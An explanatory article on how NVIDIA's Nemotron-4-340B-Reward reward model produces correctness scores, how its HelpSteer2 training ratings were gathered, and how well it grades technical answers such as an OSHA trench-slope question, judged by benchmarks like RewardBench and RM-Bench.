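# Large Reward Models as Automatic Graders of Engineering Answers

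## What is a reward model, and why use one to grade technical answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train it on people's judgements of other answers, so its score predicts how similar people would judge the new one. The answers usually come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have used reward models for text mainly to adjust a language model until its answers score higher.

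In June 2024 the chip maker NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It grades each answer separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because it scores correctness without an answer key, it is attractive to anyone with thousands of technical answers to check and few engineers to check them.

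### How human preferences became a score

A language model learns from text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page differs from the goal of following a user's instructions. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so the model has to learn this second goal from people.

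Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) needs feedback on far more behaviour than people have time to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by collecting a small number of human judgements and training a network to predict the rest. Non-expert contractors watched pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

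The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these predicted chances fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A one-point lead on the reward scale means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%.

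The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A model trained purely on comparisons therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 has no fixed meaning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had to set the zero by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries in its data. The lack of a natural zero doesn't affect choosing the better of two answers, but it makes it harder to judge whether a single answer is good enough. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has less of this problem because it learned from ratings on a fixed scale.

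Ouyang and colleagues turned the method into the standard recipe for chatbots, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for a language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they tuned the language model to score higher on the reward model. People preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences used in training were mostly those of their own labellers and researchers. A contractor can easily see that an answer rambles or ignores the question, but needs technical knowledge to notice that a figure comes from the wrong row of a safety table.

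### One engineering question

Suppose a site engineer in the United States asks a chatbot how steep the sides of a 12-foot-deep trench may be in Type C soil, the soil class that needs the flattest slopes. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, sets the maximum slope at 1½:1, or 34°, in *Sloping and Benching*, an appendix to its excavation rules.

The figure alone is not enough. The ratio runs horizontal to vertical and the angle counts from the horizontal, so an answer that gives 1:1½, or 34° from the vertical, has all the right digits and describes a wall at 56°, far steeper than the rule allows. An answer of 1:1 would be correct for Type B soil. The conditions matter too:

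- Beyond 20 feet of depth the table no longer applies, and a registered professional engineer must design the slope.
- If the ground shows distress, such as cracks opening beside the trench, the crew must cut the slope back to 2:1 or flatter.
- If machinery, traffic or stored material loads the edge, a competent person must work out how much flatter the slope has to be.

All of this holds under one country's standard. A technically correct answer to a question like this one gives the right value in the right unit, states the conditions under which that value holds, and follows the applicable procedure and standard.

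A computer can check a multiple-choice answer by matching letters, but matching is unreliable for free text. "1.5H:1V", "34 degrees from horizontal" and "a foot and a half back for every foot of depth" all state the OSHA limit, yet a program that looks for the exact string "1½:1" would fail all three. It might also pass a paragraph that quotes "1½:1" but applies it backwards.

The obvious alternative to a reward model is to have engineers grade the answers. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had registered architects and fire engineers rate answers to questions about Hong Kong's fire code. They wanted at least two ratings per answer, which meant at least 1,000 ratings for 100 open-ended questions with five answers each. Cost and time kept them from having experts rate the open-ended answers of the other models in their study. They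 also report that fire-safety experts are hard to recruit.

Another way to save expert time is to have a specialist write one reference answer per question, an answer accepted as right, and compare all other answers with it. But new questions from users won't have a reference answer yet. Reference answers can also be wrong. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) identifies errors in 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, mathematics and coding in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot test questions.

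### Metrics, LLM judges and reward models

The oldest automatic graders for free text are similarity metrics. BLEU counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore compares vector representations of the words in each. Both are repeatable and take little compute, but they require a reference answer and their scores depend on its wording. Qiu and colleagues note that valid answers to open-ended fire-safety questions may differ substantially from the reference.

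An LLM judge is a general language model with instructions to grade. NVIDIA's evaluation guide *Mastering LLM Techniques*, first posted in January 2025, describes the usual set-up. The prompt contains the task, the marking criteria, the question and the answer, and the judge returns a score with written reasons. A reference answer is optional. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) supplied one, and its judges gave the answer under test 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment with it. Each judge did this twice, with the two texts in opposite orders, because the order can affect the score. The final mark was the average, rescaled from 0 to 1.

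An ordinary reward model needs no reference answer or instructions. It takes the question and the answer and returns one or more numbers. It learns its marking criteria from ratings and stores them in its weights, so users have no marking scheme to read or edit. The distinction between reward models and LLM judges has become less clear. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* separates discriminative reward models, which output only a score, from generative ones, which write out their reasoning first. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is discriminative.

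Reward models showed promise as graders early on. In the 2020 summarisation work, the researchers measured how often various automatic metrics agreed with human labellers on which of two summaries was better. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric related to BLEU, agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models. On summaries from the better, feedback-trained model, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models' agreement was 62%. On news articles, which were absent from its training, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% agreement between labellers. The same model was also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

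That last result is encouraging for catching a swapped ratio in a trench answer, but in that case the reward model's input included the post being summarised, which contained everything needed to catch the swap. The engineer's question does not include the slope limit for Type C soil, so the reward model can check the answer against that limit only if it learned it during training. The 2020 models also tended to favour longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, against 76% for human evaluators.

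### Three ways to measure a grader

Studies of graders report their results in a few different measures, and a grader can look excellent on one and useless on another.

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure for reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark built to test such models, gives the model a question with two answers, one of which people have verified as better. The model scores each answer separately, and the pair counts as a win if the better answer scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs won, and random scoring gives 50%. The size of the gap does not matter. If the correct trench answer gets 3.4 and the upside-down one gets 3.3, the pair is a win, even though both answers would clear a pass mark of 3.

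Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If an engineer gives four answers the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though they disagree on every mark.

Cohen's kappa measures actual agreement and corrects it for luck. It compares the observed share of agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the share p<sub>e</sub> that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark:

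$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose an engineer passes 90 answers out of 100 and a grader passes all 100. They agree on 90% of the answers, but chance agreement is also 90% (0.9 × 1 for passes plus 0.1 × 0 for fails), so kappa is zero. A score of zero seems fair, since the grader passed all ten bad answers. For the four trench marks above, kappa is about −0.23.

Han and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a judge marks everything 0.3 points too low and gets a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 language models they tested as judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators at least about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. Raw agreement also tends to make a judge look better than kappa does. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review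 of medical uses, found a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of studies differ.

### From training aid to grader

NVIDIA built Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to help train a chatbot. Human ratings are expensive, so the company collected about 10,000 of them for the reward model, in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and used software to generate over 98% of the data for aligning the chatbot. Part of that data consisted of prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, and the reward model helped identify the better one.

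School mathematics problems came with known solutions, and a short program could verify whether an answer followed, for example, a formatting instruction. For these prompts, NVIDIA labeled the correct answer as better and the incorrect one as worse, a method its technical report calls "Ground-Truth-as-a-Judge". Most prompts had no objective answer, so NVIDIA first asked an LLM judge to compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the pairs where both verdicts agreed. It later switched to "Reward-Model-as-Judge", in which Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored each answer and the one with the higher score was labeled as better.

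A result on RewardBench prompted the switch. In the benchmark's Chat-Hard category, where the two answers are hard to tell apart, the reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 0.87, while the LLM judge had 0.54, barely above guessing. But the gap depends heavily on which language model is the judge. The same report lists 0.81 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in this category and between 0.70 and 0.76 for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the reward model led the best LLM judge of the time by about six points rather than 33. The benchmark is also dated. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

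Of the 456 pairs in Chat-Hard, 319 come from an adversarial set designed to fool LLM judges, often with a polished answer to a slightly different question. Spotting such an answer requires close reading of the prompt but no knowledge of soil classes.

NVIDIA's page for the model lists its intended uses as generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, both in English. The 2025 evaluation guide also recommends the Nemotron-4 reward and instruct models as evaluators and judges, for metrics "such as helpfulness, coherence, verbosity". Correctness is not among these examples, though the omission may not be significant. The guide gives the usual reasons for using such graders, which are costly annotators, missing ground truth and similarity metrics that no longer suffice. NVIDIA has not settled on reward models for this purpose. Its more recent tutorial, *Evaluate Response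 Quality with LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses an LLM judge to rate answers and tests the judge against HelpSteer2's human ratings, which it treats as ground truth.

In NVIDIA's pipeline, if a prompt had a checkable answer, the check decided the ranking, and the reward model was used only for the other prompts. Grading engineering answers with the correctness score reverses this by using a reward model where answers can often be checked. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes engineering tasks as often having a single correct answer or a narrow range of acceptable ones. The answer to the trench question, for example, is on a public website. Teams usually use a reward model for such questions because nobody has looked up and recorded the answer, and they then use the score in place of a verified answer.

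Some engineering questions have no agreed answer. Qiu and colleagues had to drop 32 of their 100 open-ended questions because the experts disagreed too much about the answers, and they note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. Grading such questions is closer to a reward model's original role of predicting a judgement. But the model learned to predict the judgement of the people who rated its training data, while these questions need a fire engineer's judgement.

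## How does Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produce a correctness score, and what does it mean?

NVIDIA made Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by replacing the final step of a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Base. The base model turns a text into a long list of numbers and uses that list to predict the next token. The reward model turns the same kind of list into five scores, including one for correctness. NVIDIA trained it on about 20,000 answers marked by people in the United States, so the correctness score is a prediction of the mark those people would have given, and its meaning depends on what they were able to check.

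### From text to five numbers

To grade an answer, a user submits the question as the user's turn of a conversation and the answer as the assistant's turn, following NVIDIA's instructions. The software splits both texts into tokens and represents each token by a vector, a list of 18,432 numbers. Each of the model's 96 layers then recalculates every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The vector for a word in the middle of an answer therefore carries no information about how the answer ends. Only the last token, which marks the end of the response, comes after the whole question and answer. The reward model uses this token's vector from the final layer, h.

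In the base model, one more step would convert h into probabilities for 256,000 possible next tokens. NVIDIA replaced this step with a linear layer that has five outputs:

$$r = Wh + b$$

W is a grid of 5 × 18,432 weights, b holds five constants and r holds the five scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant. The new layer has about 92,000 weights, while the network that computes h has 340 billion parameters. Because the final layer only computes these sums, the model can catch an upside-down trench slope only if the 96 layers before it have detected the error.

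The software returns nine numbers, but users should ignore the first four, which only keep the model compatible with older code.

The model scores an answer without writing any text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes as much computation as generating one token, while a model that explains its verdict may need hundreds. Scoring is therefore quick, although NVIDIA lists 16 data-centre GPUs as the required hardware. The drawback for engineering is that the model cannot write out its working. To check a unit conversion or a bending moment, it would have to complete the calculation in a single pass through its layers. The user also gets only one correctness score for the whole answer, which does not show which sentence lowered it.

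The question and answer together can have at most 4,096 tokens, very roughly 3,000 English words. That is ample for exchanges like those in the training data, where prompts average 713 characters and answers average 1,493. A long calculation report would not fit, nor would a question with a chapter of a standard pasted into it.

### NVIDIA's Paris example

NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, a documentation page for its data-curation software, includes a worked example with the question "I am going to Paris, what should I see?" The answer calls Paris the City of Light and says there are many amazing things to see and do, but trails off without naming any.

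The model returns five scores for this answer. Some users want a single number, and for them NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the model card, recommends multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

| Attribute | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Correctness | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.22 |
| Coherence | 3.31 | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
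| Verbosity | 0.52 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| **Total** | | | **3.32** |

If each separate score stays between 0 and 4, the total can range from −1.32 to 7.88, so 3.32 is a middling result and doesn't mean "mostly correct". Coherence contributes more to this total than correctness does, even though correctness has the largest weight.

NVIDIA's researchers found these weights by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench, the benchmark of paired answers. The weights therefore suit picking the better of two chatbot answers, but they can mislead on technical ones. Complexity has a positive weight, and raters gave high complexity marks to answers in specialist vocabulary. If an answer loses one point of correctness and gains two points of complexity, its total rises by 0.20 (−0.74 + 0.94). For grading technical correctness, the correctness score alone is better than the total.

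NVIDIA supplies a script that rounds every score to a whole number from 0 to 4, because one of its training methods needs whole numbers. NVIDIA recommends the unrounded scores for ranking and filtering. With rounding, a correct trench answer at 3.4 and an upside-down one at 3.3 would both get a 3.

The documentation prints the unrounded correctness score as 1.6484375, but most of the decimals in scores like this carry no information. The model runs in a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, or about 0.016.

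### Training on marks

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how they trained the model. For each answer in the dataset, the network predicted five scores, and the training software compared them with the raters' marks. The measure of error was the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(r_{ik} - y_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here r<sub>ik</sub> is the predicted score of answer i on attribute k, y<sub>ik</sub> is the raters' mark, and N is the number of answers. If the raters gave a 3 for correctness, a prediction of 2 adds 1 to the sum and a prediction of 1 adds 4. Training changes the network's parameters step by step to make L smaller.

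The researchers made two passes through the data in batches of 128 answers, for a total of only about 320 updates. They kept the version with the lowest error on the 5% of the data they had held back. These updates taught the reward model how raters turn what they notice into marks. Its information about subjects such as soil classes or pipe fittings comes almost entirely from the base model's earlier training on 9 trillion tokens of text, which ends in June 2023.

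When the right mark is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible marks. Suppose the network cannot determine whether a slope of 1½:1 is right for Type C soil, and similar answers got a 4 half the time and a 1 the other half. The best prediction is then 2.5, even though raters might never give such an answer a middling mark. A score of 2.5 can therefore mean that the answer is mediocre or that the model can't determine whether it is good or bad, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

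A model that could not tell good answers from bad would minimise its error by giving every answer the average mark, which for correctness in this dataset is 2.96. On the raters' scale, a 3 means mostly accurate, with nothing false. A correctness score near 3 on an obscure engineering question deserves some suspicion, because the model would give roughly the same score if it had no basis for judging the answer.

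The scores also don't show how much raters would disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller reward model on HelpSteer2 in much the same way, with squared error and combined marks. The average gap between its scores for the two answers to a prompt was 1.57 points when raters agreed on which answer was better. The gap was nearly as large, at 1.34 points, when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

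### Comparing scores from different questions

Most reward models learn from comparisons, through the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>r</sub>, the training loss is

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. The lack of a natural zero is only part of the problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. Training compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so every prompt can have an offset of its own. Take any function f of the prompt and add it to the scores:

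$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

The term f(x) appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The loss is therefore the same for r′ and r, even if f(x) is +5 for questions about trenches and −5 for questions about Paris, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

The formula doesn't limit the scale either. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.31 at one point to 0.05 at three, so training can keep pushing the scores apart. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose final training stage used comparisons, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65. An answer at −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. NVIDIA released that model in October 2024, and its model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, states that the scores rank answers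 to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. A team that replaced Nemotron-4-340B-Reward with this newer model and kept its pass mark of 3 would fail all of those RewardBench answers.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward doesn't have per-prompt offsets, because it was trained to match each score to a mark on a fixed scale. Adding 5 to all scores for trench questions, for example, would increase the squared error. This makes an absolute threshold possible, such as "send every answer below 3 to an engineer", and Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data for this reason. They also call the scores well calibrated, by which they mean only that the scores usually fall between 0 and 4 and that each whole number has a description in words. This doesn't imply that any particular share of answers scoring 3 are correct.

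Comparing scores across questions also depends on the raters having used the scale consistently. They could mark an answer about Paris from general knowledge and a quick search. To mark an answer about trench slopes, they needed to find the right table and apply it correctly. If they could not, a 4 means only that they saw nothing wrong, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a 4 on an easy question. The model learns to predict both marks and reports them on one scale.

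Marks on a fixed scale lose some detail too. The same raters stated which of the two answers they preferred, and when both answers had the same helpfulness mark, the raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Two engineering answers with equal scores may therefore differ in ways that raters would notice in a direct comparison.

### Whose questions, whose answers

More than 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts come from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang, Dong and colleagues added a small number of their own prompts, mainly for business uses such as summarising a document. They grouped the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across topics, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts. About 29% of the samples are conversations with several turns.

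They removed prompts that contained code because the raters had no expertise in programming. Raters also had to skip any remaining task that required them to write or understand non-trivial code, contained personal information, needed another language or asked about the assistant itself. No rule excluded questions that need other kinds of expertise, so a question about trench slopes in Type C soil would have gone to the same raters. Excluding code was sensible, and the same reasoning applies to structural, electrical and chemical engineering.

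The researchers do not report how many prompts concern engineering. Some probably do, since ShareGPT users asked about whatever they needed, but a dataset of 10,681 prompts spread over 1,000 topics can have only a handful on a speciality such as excavation safety.

Each prompt in the training data has two answers from different sources. NVIDIA's language models wrote about 86% of the answers, the open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. Language models from early 2024 or earlier, with 8 to 340 billion parameters, made most of the mistakes in the data. Newer models make fewer crude errors, so grading their answers more often requires finding subtle ones, and the training data has fewer examples of those.

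### What the raters did

NVIDIA hired about 1,000 raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. All were in the United States and fluent in English. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt, one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

The full name of the correctness attribute in the guidelines is "Correctness/Completeness". In shortened form, the marks are:

- **4:** completely accurate, with no necessary detail missing.
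- **3:** mostly accurate, with a small amount of information missing but nothing false or misleading.
- **2:** a mix of correct and incorrect information; details may be missing.
- **1:** some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete.
- **0:** completely wrong, or no attempt at the task.

Raters could tick boxes to record incorrect or irrelevant information, missing key information, or a false premise in the question. They also noted how confident they were in the correctness mark. Under the guidelines, raters were to choose the lowest level, "Not confident/Unsure", only when they could not verify the key information.

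That last option would be useful for engineering answers, but the reward model has no output for it because it is trained to predict only the five ratings. A 4 from a rater who found the OSHA table counts the same in training as a 4 from a rater who gave up looking for it.

After marking the answers, the same raters made preference comparisons, and the guidelines for this step tell them to search the internet when they are unsure about correctness. One of the examples shows the care that NVIDIA hoped for. It asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the two answers, 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., are both wrong. The explanation gives both correct times, 5 a.m. the next day during standard time and 4 a.m. during daylight saving time.

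A web search settles that question in a minute. It can also settle the trench question if the rater finds the right appendix and reads the ratio in the right order. It helps much less when the answer is in a manufacturer's manual or a paywalled standard, or when the rater has to redo a calculation. In those cases, a rater without training in the field can judge only whether the answer sounds right and covers what the question asked.

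### From several marks to one

At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, they dropped the prompt and both its answers, which removed about 10% of the samples. Scale AI also reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others. In total, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

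The agreement figures below are quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappas, which weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Final kappa | Mean mark | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 |
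| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 |

The final kappa of 0.793 for correctness is high, but part of the rise from 0.472 was inevitable because keeping only the three closest of five marks increases agreement. The rest of the rise is more informative, because NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified the guidelines for unclear cases during the work. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

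Zhang and colleagues later analysed the data with the discarded annotations restored. They inferred each rater's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness marks and found a kappa of 0.389. In 24% of the pairs, raters preferred different answers, and their preferences were more than slight. These figures concern preferences rather than correctness marks, so they can't be compared directly with 0.793, but they give a better idea of how much ordinary raters differ before the data is filtered.

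Most of the disagreement had little to do with facts. In a sample of disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that differences in length played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, and errors in 24%. They note that errors can be hard to detect during annotation. In their example, raters were divided over an answer that a mathematician would reject at once. The question was about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory, and the answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers.

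Discarding outliers makes sense for chatbot training. In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of five marks of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain average is 0.8, but the three closest marks average 0, which is surely nearer the truth if the fifth rater was careless. On a technical question, though, the outlier may be the only rater who checked the answer. Suppose two raters give the upside-down trench answer a 4, and a third, who has found the OSHA table, gives it a 0. Two more raters are added and also give it a 4. The final mark is then 4, and the reward model is trained to score this answer as completely correct. A rater who was often right when the majority was wrong would also look unreliable, and might have all their marks discarded.

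Nobody has published a count of how often this happened. But the procedure favors consensus, and consensus among people without the relevant training is less reliable in a specialist field than on everyday questions.

### Accuracy and completeness in one number

The model card defines correctness as "Inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors". The documentation page with the Paris example describes it as "factual accuracy", which is probably how a user would read the word, but the model card's definition is fuller and closer to what the raters marked.

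The Paris answer has a correctness score of 1.65, which lies between "mostly wrong or incomplete" and a mix of right and wrong on the raters' scale. The answer contains no factual error, since Paris does have many things to see, but it does not name a single sight. A low correctness score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an answer contains a mistake.

Two answers to the trench question show why this matters. The short one gives only the slope, "1½ horizontal to 1 vertical, or 34° from the horizontal". The long one covers cracks, heavy loads and the 20-foot limit, but gives the slope as 1:1, the limit for Type B soil. A crew in sound ground with no load at the edge could safely follow the short answer, but would cut the trench too steep if they followed the long one. Under the guidelines, the short answer should get a 3, or a 2 if the rater considers the missing conditions important.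 The long answer should get a 2 at most, because it contains false information. Careful raters might therefore give both a 2, and a rater who doesn't notice the wrong ratio would give the long answer a 4.

The scale separates accuracy from completeness at one point, between 2 and 3. Only answers with nothing false in them can get a 3 or 4, and those two marks differ mostly in how much detail is missing. A mark of 2 or lower can reflect errors, omissions or both. If the raters had caught every error, a score well above 2.5 would suggest an accurate answer, while a score below 2.5 could mean that something was either wrong or missing.

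Some evidence suggests that raters thought about how informative an answer was far more often than whether it was true. NVIDIA's researchers collected the raters' written reasons for preferring one answer to another and had a language model sort 6,618 of them by topic. About 64% discussed how informative the answers were, 22% how rigorous and 16% how truthful. Raters may have left out truth simply because both answers were true. The reasons also explain preferences rather than correctness marks, though the same people gave both.

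### Five scores, but little separate evidence

Of the five scores, helpfulness and correctness are closely related, so high scores on both don't amount to two independent checks. In HelpSteer2, the raters' marks for the two attributes have a correlation of 0.943, so they share about 89% of their variance (0.943² ≈ 0.89). Given the helpfulness mark, the correctness mark typically differs from its expected value by only about 0.42 points on the five-step scale. Some of that difference must be noise, because raters didn't agree perfectly on either attribute. In the Paris example, the model's helpfulness and correctness scores are 0.03 apart.

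Wang and colleagues attribute the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness to the quality of the answers. They argue that once nearly all answers are fluent and clear, factual accuracy largely decides how helpful an answer is. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, which had weaker answers, the correlation was 0.85. Their explanation is plausible, but the rating process could also have produced the high correlation. The same person gave both marks within a few minutes, and helpfulness, the "overall quality rating", came first on the form. A good overall impression could easily have carried over to the correctness mark, especially where the rater couldn't check the facts. The correlation doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. This matters for engineering answers because, if impressions did carry over, a pleasant, well-organised answer gets a higher correctness mark than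 it deserves.

The model's design adds to the overlap because both scores are weighted sums of the same vector h, so an error that is not represented in h affects neither score. A later experiment suggests that the separate correctness output adds little to the ranking of answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on helpfulness ratings did about as well on RewardBench (93.0%) as one trained on all five attributes (92.4%).

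Coherence is more distinct from correctness, but it does little to separate good answers. The average mark is 3.64 out of 4, so most answers are near the top, and the final kappa of 0.428 shows that raters often disagreed about the small differences between them. A high coherence score is also not evidence that an answer is true. In the guidelines, an example answer claiming that eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul is marked 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. Similarly, an answer that gives the trench slope as 1:1 throughout is coherent even if that slope is wrong. A low coherence score can be worth following up, because raters marked down contradictions, such as a slope of 1½:1 in one paragraph and 56° from the horizontal in the next.

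The complexity and verbosity scores vary separately from correctness, but neither measures quality. Raters placed each answer on a range from simple to expert language and from brief to wordy. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish length from merit, and in their data verbosity and helpfulness are barely correlated (0.06). The complexity score needs the most care when the answer is technical. NVIDIA's model card describes it as the "intellectual depth required to write" the answer, but the guidelines told raters to judge vocabulary and sentence structure. A 4 means that the answer reads as though a lawyer, scientist, engineer or doctor could have written it, so a wrong answer in fluent engineering language can also score a 4.

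## Can it tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one?

A large reward model can't reliably tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, at least in mathematics and code. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had 92.0% pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, the highest score as of June 2024. RM-Bench, released later that year, mostly pairs a right answer with a wrong one by the same writer, so the two differ in little except the error. On RM-Bench, the model's accuracy was 59.8% in mathematics and 59.4% in code, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the difference between the RewardBench and RM-Bench scores comes from how researchers built the pairs.

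### What the 92.0% on RewardBench measured

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Wang and colleagues report that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's accuracy was 95.8% in Chat, 87.1% in Chat-Hard, 91.5% in Safety and 93.7% in Reasoning. Its overall score of 92.0% is the mean of the four. Reasoning is the category nearest to engineering. It has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs, and each subject counts for half of the Reasoning score.

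The model ranked first because of its lead in Chat-Hard. It scored lower in Reasoning than several other models, including ArmoRM, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, which got 97.3%. By October 2024 NVIDIA listed five models above it overall, the highest being NVIDIA's own Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward at 94.1%.

All of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's percentages come from its weighted total, which NVIDIA had tuned on RewardBench itself. They don't measure how often the correctness score alone was higher for the right answer.

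A grader can also pick the better answer in many of the pairs without checking a single claim. In one part of the Chat category, Lambert and colleagues paired answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, with answers from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Another part pairs answers marked 10 out of 10 with answers marked 1. The stronger model's answers are more often correct, but they also tend to be longer, smoother and better organised, so a grader that has learned only to recognise a strong model's writing style will usually choose correctly.

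A cruder giveaway in the mathematics pairs is the format of the final result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answers put it in a LaTeX box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A short program could pick the right answer by looking for the box, without doing any mathematics.

The code pairs, which match correct code with a buggy version, are less open to this shortcut, and the model must have done well on them. Even if it judged every mathematics pair correctly, it would need at least 87.4% accuracy on code to reach its Reasoning score of 93.7%. So it could often spot a bug when the two versions were otherwise the same. Its much lower accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs suggests that this skill does not carry over well to comparing two separately written solutions.

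### Same writer, one subtle error

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed the shortcut by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write both answers for about four-fifths of the questions, including all those on chat, mathematics and code. For mathematics and code, they had it answer each problem several times and kept one right and one wrong attempt. They checked the mathematics answers against known solutions and the code with unit tests (small programs that run the code on sample inputs). They dropped problems that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.

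For factual chat questions, GPT-4o was shown 23 examples of how to corrupt a text and then corrupted its own correct answers. Human annotators checked each pair, and only 183 of 519 questions had a correct original and an incorrect corrupted version. The safety pairs instead test whether the grader prefers a refusal over a harmful answer, or a useful answer over a needless refusal. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful answers.

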